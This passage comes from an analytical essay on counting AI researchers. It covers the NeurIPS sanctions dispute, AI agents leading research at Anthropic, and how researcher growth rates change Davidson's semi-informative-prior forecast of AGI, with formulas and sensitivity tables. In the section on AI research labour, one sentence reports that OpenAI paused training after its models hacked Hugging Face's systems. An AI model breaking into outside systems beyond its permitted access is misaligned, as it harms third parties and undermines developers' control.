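Political disputes can also break a series. On 23 March 2026, NeurIPS released a handbook that tied submissions to compliance with US sanctions. According to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the handbook barred people representing sanctioned entities from "services" such as peer review and publication. The China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers or provide academic services to the conference.

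On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) said it would stop accepting applications to fund attendance at NeurIPS. Later that day NeurIPS withdrew the rule, as Baptista, reporting for Reuters, describes. NeurIPS explained that the handbook had linked by mistake to a government tool covering far more restrictions than the conference has to follow, and apologised. The ban on submissions again covers only the US Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals list. (An AI-generated summary beside Caixin's article gives that list as the basis of the withdrawn rule, which conflicts with both accounts.)

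The withdrawal did not fully end the dispute. The Wire China (2026) reported in April that CAST still would not count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 as academic achievements when assessing scientists' work. That gives some researchers in China a reason to send their best papers elsewhere.

The effect on a count could be large, because about 41% of NeurIPS authors worked in China in 2025. Suppose the true elite grows by 32% a year, but half of the authors in China stay away one year. NeurIPS loses about a fifth of its expected authors, and measured growth is 5%. If they all return the next year, measured growth is 66%. If NeurIPS instead filled the empty places by accepting more of the remaining submissions, the total would look normal but include people whose papers would otherwise have been rejected.

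The figure of half is invented, and the real loss may be much smaller. Someone counting researchers could test for a loss by checking whether authors in China who had papers at NeurIPS in 2025 appear at ICLR or ICML instead. Pooling the three conferences would include people who switched between them but miss those who moved to domestic conferences, which CAST said it would fund instead. If that shift continues, the gap will widen for years, and the series will understate growth throughout.

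### Research by AI systems

*Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (Wallsten, 2026) has one author, but Anthropic's AI model Claude carried out the study under Wallsten's direction. Language models read the acknowledgments of 11,718 economics working papers, and ChatGPT ran an independent replication. The author count would be the same if Wallsten had read the acknowledgments himself.

Wallsten's results suggest that such work has so far rarely shown up in papers. The share of papers thanking a human research assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT's release to 37% after it, while the share disclosing AI use rose from zero to about 5%. These figures probably lag behind actual use, because economists may use AI without saying so and papers appear well after the research is done.

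AI companies report much heavier use. Raj's *AI is now building AI* cites Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, and means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at or above level 3, at which the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None of the areas Anthropic measured has reached level 5, full autonomy.

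Anthropic also says that about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, are doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any time. Counting each agent as one researcher would add more people than the 20,900 Zeki tracks at ten companies, while counting each as a hundredth of a researcher would add 300. The right weight presumably rises as models improve, so the measured growth rate would depend largely on the weights chosen.

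The 26% figure has to be converted into a gain in output to measure its effect on research effort. If Claude did 26% of the work and took up no human time, the same staff could do 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much. If supervision took a quarter of the time people used to spend on those tasks, the gain would fall from 35% to 24%, and if it took half, to 15%. The calculation also assumes that people would otherwise have done the tasks Claude leads, but staff may be giving it extra jobs that were not worth a person's time.

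The figure is uncertain. Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

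METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

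There is good reason to doubt that the speed-up will last. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Human review of that code has since become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If writing code took 40% of researchers' time and AI made it instantaneous, research would go 1.67 times as fast, and better coding models could not raise that further.

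Faster growth would continue only if AI kept taking over the remaining parts. The rise from under 1% to 26% is some evidence that this is happening, but that rise happened over six months at one company.

AI labour can also disappear much faster than human labour. OpenAI says in a September 2026 post on automated research that it would slow or stop development if continuing posed an unacceptable safety risk. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI had already paused some training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup. A pause that covered research agents could remove much of a laboratory's AI labour within days without changing its staff roster.

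It therefore makes sense to keep people and AI systems in separate series. Up to 2025, a series of human researchers probably misses little AI-led work, since the AI-led share was still below 1% at Anthropic in February 2026. It may already miss a good deal of AI help at the lower levels, such as writing code under close direction. From 2026 onwards, human researcher-years alone could greatly understate the growth in research effort.

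## Using an elite growth rate in an effort-based forecast of AGI

With Davidson's central settings, the chance of AGI between the end of 2026 and 2036 is 4.4% if research effort grows at 8.8% a year, the growth rate of all AI papers in OpenAlex. It is 8.0% if effort grows at 32% a year, roughly the growth rate of the number of distinct NeurIPS authors. More than tripling the growth rate therefore less than doubles the probability. Other inputs to the model matter at least as much, and some are harder to measure than the number of good researchers.

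### From growth rate to probability

The calculation starts with calendar years and then adjusts for how fast the field grows.

1. Davidson treats each year since 1956, when the field held its founding conference at Dartmouth, as one trial. All trials have the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He represents his initial view as if the model had already seen one success and 299 failures, which makes the first-trial probability 1/300.
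2. Each real failure adds one to the count, so after n failed years the chance for the next year is 1/(300 + n).
3. The chance that the next m years all fail is a product of fractions in which almost everything cancels, leaving (299 + n)/(299 + n + m). The chance of at least one success is therefore m/(299 + n + m). With 64 failed years by 2020 and 16 more until 2036, this is 16/379, or 4.2%.
4. In the researcher-year version, where a trial is a 1% increase in total researcher-years, a field growing at g_exp (4.3%) gets through 4.23 trials a year. Davidson chooses the new first-trial probability, about 1 in 1,270, so that a field growing at this rate gets the same forecast as in the calendar-year version.
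5. A field growing at g_act gets through k times as many trials a year, where k = ln(1 + g_act)/ln(1 + g_exp). Replacing 64 and 16 with 64k and 16k gives the working formula:

Chance of AGI in 2020–2036 = 16k/(299 + 80k)

The formula reproduces Davidson's published results to within a tenth of a percentage point.

| g_act | k | Formula | Davidson's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.70 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
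| 7% | 1.61 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 11% | 2.48 | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| 16% | 3.53 | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 21% | 4.53 | 11.0% | 11% |

If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 70k failed trials, with 10k left until 2036. The formula becomes 10k/(299 + 80k), which is five-eighths of the earlier figure at any growth rate.

| Series | Growth a year | k | Chance of AGI, end of 2026 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
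| AI papers in OpenAlex, 2013–2024 | 8.8% | 2.00 | 4.4% |
| NeurIPS orals, 2019–2025 | 14% | 3.11 | 5.7% |
| Distinct NeurIPS authors, 2019–2025 | about 32% | 6.59 | 8.0% |

Each further increase in the growth rate raises the result by less, because faster growth adds failed trials to the past as well as new trials to the future. The result stays below 10/80, or 12.5%, however large k becomes. Raising growth from 11% to 12% adds only a quarter of a percentage point.

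This also limits the damage from biases in conference counts. If growth is held constant at the 2019 to 2025 rate for NeurIPS submissions, the formula gives 6.9%. The rate for accepted papers gives 7.2%, and the rate for author slots gives 8.3%. The rising acceptance rate therefore adds 0.3 percentage points, and longer author lists add about one.

### Why a trial is a percentage increase

Davidson bases this definition on an economic model of research:

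dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how earlier progress affects later work. Each advance makes researchers more productive if φ is positive, while ideas get harder to find if it is negative.

As long as φ is below 1, A is proportional to total researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). If φ = 0.5, a 1% increase in researcher-years raises A by about 2%, whether the field has done a thousand researcher-years or a million. Davidson assumes that every 1% improvement in technology has the same chance of producing AGI. The evidence for keeping φ below 1 is that research workforces grew exponentially during the twentieth century while technology improved at a roughly constant rate.

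He also tried treating each researcher-year as a trial. In an exponentially growing field, this would leave the forecaster as confident of success in the coming year after a thousand years of failure as before, which he considers unreasonable.

A list with a fixed number of names is especially unsuitable under the percentage definition. Zero growth makes k zero, so the working formula gives no chance of AGI. The formula fails because it assumes steady exponential growth. When the number of researchers is constant, total effort still rises, but each year adds a smaller percentage to the total. Suppose a list has 100 names every year and the field had already done 1,000 researcher-years by 1956. The total is then 8,000 in 2026 and 9,000 in 2036, and the chance of AGI in that decade is 0.8%. The calendar-year version gives 2.6%, and the difference comes entirely from the compiler's decision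 to list 100 names.

### When quality weights cancel

A constant quality weight cancels out of the growth rate of total effort, just as a constant elite share does. If top researchers always make up 10% of the field and each counts as ten ordinary ones, the average researcher counts as 1.9 ordinary ones every year, so total effort grows by the same percentage as it would without the weight.

The weight matters only if the top group's share changes. Suppose the field grows 20% a year, but the top group's share falls from 10% to 5% over ten years. The average weight per researcher then falls from 1.9 to 1.45, so weighted effort grows 16.8% a year instead of 20%. If these growth rates are treated as constant, the forecast falls by only half a percentage point, from 6.7% to 6.2%.

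Some changes in quality also cancel out, because the model compares AI with other fields. If the elite grows as the square root of headcount in every field, both logarithms in k halve, so k stays the same. AI's elite would grow by 5.4% at 11% headcount growth, and a typical field's elite would grow by 2.1% instead of 4.3%, so the forecast would still be 5.0%.

Quality weighting therefore changes the forecast only if AI's elite grows at a different rate relative to headcount than the elites of the fields behind g_exp. If each 1% of headcount growth comes with b% growth in the elite in AI and c% in the typical field, the corrected k is the headcount-based k multiplied by b/c.

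| Slope in AI | Slope in other fields | k at 11% headcount growth | Chance of AGI, end of 2026 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.48 | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.48 | 5.0% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.86 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 3.31 | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.24 | 3.1% |

A forecaster gets the 3.1% in the last row by applying a square root to the number of AI researchers while leaving g_exp at 4.3%. That would be right only if other fields' elites grew as fast as their headcounts. A forecaster who adjusts AI for quality therefore needs to adjust the comparison fields the same way, though even AI's slope is hard to measure.

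### What g_exp measures

Davidson takes the 4.3% from a 2017 series of "effective" researchers by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Economists usually calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, and this series appears to be calculated the same way. Davidson's preferred g_act comes from counts of peer-reviewed papers, so k compares two different kinds of quantity.

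The difference could be large for AI. If, hypothetically, spending on AI research grew 40% a year and skilled wages grew 10%, the effective number of researchers would grow 27%, even if the number of people or papers grew much more slowly. Spending on expensive equipment can thus add "effective researchers" without anyone joining the field. Much AI spending goes on computing power, which Davidson handles in a separate version of the model, so including it in researcher-years as well would count some growth twice.

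A forecaster could make the comparison fairer by using publication counts on both sides. Price's doubling time of 15 years for all of science is equivalent to growth of 4.7% a year. Using that rate with 8.8% growth in AI papers lowers the forecast from 4.4% to 4.1%. For an elite count, the closest match is Price's doubling time of 20 years for higher-quality science, or 3.5% a year. Using that with 32% growth in NeurIPS authors raises the forecast from 8.0% to 8.5%. Price's data are too old to settle the right value, but it is reassuring that the forecasts change so little.

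The choice of reference fields makes more difference. Davidson notes that growth rates vary widely among fields, and that large fields dominate a national total. A few big ones growing at 1% and many small ones at 8% could produce the same 4.3%. He therefore also tries 8.6%, the top of the range for Bloom's individual fields. With 11% growth in AI, this lowers the chance of AGI in 2020–2036 from 7.9% to 5.1%. (The appendix table with these results carries the heading 4.3%, but its values match 8.6%.)

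### The missing early decades

The model counts failures from 1956, but the longest conference series starts in 1987. Extending a recent growth rate back to 1956 fills the gap with failures that may never have happened.

The early decades matter because a small field can double its total effort with very little work. At a constant growth rate, each year has the same number of trials, so the 31 years before the first NeurIPS, which the conference series doesn't cover, contain 44% of all the failed trials up to the end of 2026.

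When growth has been uneven, the forecaster needs total researcher-years, R, at three dates. Trials are easiest to measure in "typical years", where one typical year is the number of trials a field growing at 4.3% completes in a year.

- Failed trials: N = ln(R in 2026/R in 1956)/ln(1.043)
- Trials to come: F = ln(R in 2036/R in 2026)/ln(1.043)
- Chance of AGI from the end of 2026 to 2036: F/(299 + N + F)

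Suppose the elite grew 7% a year from 1956 to 2013 and 25% a year after that. The later rate is the actual growth of NeurIPS accepted papers from 2013 to 2025, but the earlier rate is invented. If 7% growth had also held before 1956, total effort would grow 47-fold from 1956 to 2013, 6.2-fold from 2013 to 2026 and 8.4-fold from 2026 to 2036.

| Growth used | Failed trials, in typical years | Trials in 2026–2036, in typical years | Chance of AGI |
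|---|---|---|---|
| 7% to 2013, then 25% | 135 | 51 | 10.4% |
| 25% throughout | 371 | 53 | 7.3% |
| 7% throughout | 112 | 16 | 3.8% |

Someone with only the recent series would use the middle row and underestimate the chance of AGI by about three percentage points. Nearly all the error comes from the past, where assuming 25% growth gives almost three times as many failed trials as the true history. In the true history, the years up to 2013 account for 68% of the failed trials but only 16% of the researcher-years.

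Davidson thought slower growth in the past would make little difference. In a footnote to the copy on Open Philanthropy's website, he compares 16% growth throughout with 11% growth until 2020 and 16% afterwards. Slower past growth means fewer failures, which raises the forecast. But it also means the current workforce is small compared with all past effort, so total effort takes years to reach its new growth rate, which lowers the forecast. The two effects nearly cancel in that example, where the formulas give 9.7% in both cases. They don't cancel in the NeurIPS example, because the gap between the two rates is much larger and total effort has had 13 years to catch up.

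The forecast changes little with the early growth rate. Any rate from 3% to 11% before 2013, followed by 25%, gives a forecast between 9.5% and 11.3%. An error in the level of effort matters even less. If total effort in 1956 was half the assumed amount, the failed trials increase by 16 typical years and the forecast falls from 10.4% to 10.1%.

Rough endpoints may therefore be enough for the early decades. Going from the ten people that Davidson sometimes assumes for 1956 to the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 takes average growth of 12% a year, or 9.5% if the field started with 50 people. The founders of a field and one conference's authors are different populations, but the calculation rules out 32% growth for the whole period.

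The model also allows a later start. Davidson considers 2000, when he estimates that a computer with roughly the processing power of a human brain first became affordable. At 11% growth, a 2000 start raises the forecast from 5.0% to 6.4% and removes the need to count failures before NeurIPS existed. But the forecaster still needs an estimate of total effort by 2000. Davidson also gives late starts much less weight for researcher-years than for computing power, so better data alone don't justify choosing 2000.

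### Extending growth forwards

A recent growth rate is no safer a guide to the next ten years. If NeurIPS kept growing at 32% a year, it would have about 410,000 authors in 2035. In another footnote, Davidson starts from an estimate of 22,000 researchers and extends 12.9% annual growth to 2100. The result is 360 million people, about 5% of the world's population when he wrote. He expects the number of researchers to level off by then, unless AI systems add to it.

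In the two-period example, if growth returns to 7% after 2026, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.8% instead of 10.4%. Total effort keeps growing faster than 7% for some years, because the 2026 workforce is very large compared with all the work done before.

The forecast depends more on the future growth rate than on the early one. Varying early growth between 3% and 11% changes the forecast by less than two percentage points, while slowing future growth from 25% to 7% lowers it by more than three and a half points. Even an accurate elite count covers only past growth, so the forecaster still has to judge whether money, students and supervisors can keep up with future growth.

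### How much the other inputs matter

The table shows how each input affects the chance of AGI in 2020–2036. g_act is 11% unless the row lists another value, except in the calendar-year and computing-power versions. The figures come from Davidson's tables and the footnotes on Open Philanthropy's site.

| Input | Change | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/1000 to 1/50 | 3.3% to 16% |
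| What counts as a trial | Calendar years to computing power | 4% to 15% |
| g_act | 3% to 21% | 3.2% to 11% |
| g_exp | 8.6% to 4.3% | 5.1% to 7.9% |
| Start of the count | 1956 to 2000 | 8% to 10% |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 to 1 | 6% to 8% |

"Virtual successes" are the assumed successes that the model starts with, before any data. If it starts with half a virtual success instead of one, each real failure lowers the estimate twice as fast.

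The growth rate affects the forecast less than the first-trial probability does, but its effect is still substantial, especially for forecasters who expected AGI to be hard. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, raising growth from 3% to 21% increases the forecast probability of AGI nearly fivefold, from 1.1% to 5.3%. With 1/50, the same change raises it only from 11% to 17%. A better count of researchers is therefore most useful to forecasters who start out sceptical.

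Davidson's final estimate gives the researcher-year version only 30% of the initial weight. Calendar years and computing power get 30% each, and the remaining 10% goes to AGI being impossible. The 3.6-point gap between the OpenAlex and NeurIPS results would change such an average by only about one point. (The exact amount differs because the model shifts weight away from versions that expected AGI sooner.)

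Researcher growth also affects the computing-power version, though less visibly. In one of his methods, Davidson estimates how many doublings of computing power are worth one doubling of research. He uses an OpenAI finding that the computation needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, fell 44-fold in seven years, or by about 5.5 halvings. At 11% growth, total researcher-years doubled about once in that time, so he values one doubling of research at 5.5 doublings of computing power. If researcher-years had grown at 32%, they would have doubled 2.8 times, and each doubling would be worth only about two doublings of computing power.

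A lower ratio makes past and future increases in computing power count for more. With conservative spending, Davidson's table gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 when the ratio is 5 and 13% when it is 1. A forecaster who changes g_act should therefore update this ratio too. This has little effect on the final estimate because the method has only 5% of the weight.

### Objections to the model

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* questions the most influential input, the probability that the first trial succeeds. The commenter accepts a sequence of attempts as a rough model, but doubts that there is a clear-cut first trial, let alone one with a sensible probability that bears on all later trials, and calls the approach "useless".

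Part of this objection has a good answer. The size of a trial is arbitrary, but changing it makes almost no difference if the forecaster keeps the same overall expectations. Dividing each year into twelve monthly trials, for example, requires a first-trial probability about a twelfth as large. Davidson also shows that the model can be stated without trials, as a probability distribution over the total effort needed. A first-trial probability of 1/300 then means an even chance of success within 299 years of typical effort, a figure people can debate without deciding what happened in 1956.

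The harder part is justifying 299 years instead of 50 or 1,000. Davidson compares AGI with other ambitious research goals, transformative technologies and famous mathematical conjectures. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2022) considers the choice of these comparisons among the most important parts of the framework, and describes it as subjective. More data on AI researchers cannot resolve this. (Epoch AI also gives the first-trial probability as 4%, apparently confusing it with the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. Using 4% in the formula by mistake would more than double the forecast at 11% growth, from 5.0% to 11.2%.)

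Davidson admits that a constant chance per trial is also unrealistic. AGI may need several advances in sequence, in which case the first decades had almost no chance of success. He simulated such models and found that after about 50 years they agreed with his main one to within a factor of two. This agreement depends on treating the number of remaining steps as unknown. Someone who knew that five hard steps remained would get a much lower probability.

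The model's biggest omission is evidence of what AI systems can do. It uses only the amount of effort and the fact that AGI does not yet exist, so its forecast would be the same whether current systems were useless or could do nearly everything people can. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term probabilities too high, because AI systems were not nearly as capable as AGI. Assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025 lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%.

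AI systems are much more capable now, so the same kind of evidence may well support the opposite conclusion. Its effect could easily outweigh the 3.6 points between the low and high growth rates. Growth is also evidence of progress, because people and money move into a field that is producing results. The model includes the work new researchers do, but not what their arrival implies about the work already done.

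### Choosing a measure

The table rates each measure on the three tests for any count: whether the standard, the role of luck, and the share of good researchers missed stay constant over time. The ratings don't cover errors in the level of the count.

| Measure | Constant standard | Constant role of luck | Constant share missed | Use in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | None applied | Does not arise | Fair: changes in vocabulary bring in existing work | Low case |
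| Fixed-number citation lists, such as AI 2000 | Poor: the bar rises as the field grows | Unknown | Poor: the number of places never changes | None |
| Top 2% of a subfield by citations | Poor: follows the size of the subfield | Unknown | Fair | Adds nothing to headcount |
| Clarivate's list | Poor: frequent changes in rules and screening | Unknown | Poor: omits conference papers | None |
| Citation series recomputed with one fixed bar | Good, if newcomers do not distort the average | Fair | Fair: misses unpublished work | Best candidate, but somebody has to build it |
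| NeurIPS main-track authors | Poor: NeurIPS accepts a nearly constant share | Fair: no clear trend in reviewer agreement | Poor: venue switching, longer author lists and company secrecy | High case |
| NeurIPS orals | Poor: depends on the timetable | Poor: format and selection vary | Poor | None |
| Sampled trackers | Same as the conference they sample | Same as the conference | Same, but with career histories | Correcting author counts |
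| Company rosters | Poor: depends on budgets | Unknown | Fair: includes some people who publish little | Supplement for recent years |

Growth in NeurIPS authors is a reasonable high case despite the measure's ratings, because most known errors in the past six years inflate measured growth. Company secrecy lowers it, but would have to hide a large and rising share of the elite to cancel the effects of venue switching and longer author lists. Growth in all AI papers is a reasonable low case, since they include much applied work with little bearing on AGI and have grown far more slowly than the leading conferences.

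### Reporting a range

A single growth rate hides too many choices. A forecaster who uses an elite count could report the result in five steps.

1. Name the series, the cut-off rule and the years covered, and give growth as a compound rate.
2. Estimate total effort in 1956, at the start of the recent series and today, instead of extending the recent rate backwards. State which part is data and which is assumption.
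3. Calculate one case in which recent growth continues and one in which it slows.
4. Use the same definition of a researcher for AI and for the comparison fields. If that is impossible, repeat the calculation with g_exp at 8.6%.
5. Show every growth case at several first-trial probabilities, so that readers can see which disagreement matters more.

The table does this for the end of 2026 to 2036, using a g_exp of 4.3%. Its low case extends the OpenAlex rate to the whole period. The other two cases use 7% growth until 2013 and 25% until 2026, as in the earlier example, because nobody has counted distinct NeurIPS authors far enough back.

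| Growth in research effort | First-trial probability 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.8% throughout | 1.7% | 4.4% | 7.7% |
| 7% to 2013, 25% to 2026, then 7% | 2.7% | 6.8% | 12% |
| 7% to 2013, then 25% | 4.3% | 10% | 18% |

At Davidson's central first-trial probability, the forecast probability of AGI ranges from about 4% to 10%. Across his preferred range of first-trial probabilities, 1/1000 to 1/100, it ranges from about 2% to 18%. Both results use only the researcher-year version and don't adjust for what current AI systems can do. For comparison, a forecaster who discarded all the growth data and counted calendar years instead would get 2.6% with a first-trial probability of 1/300.
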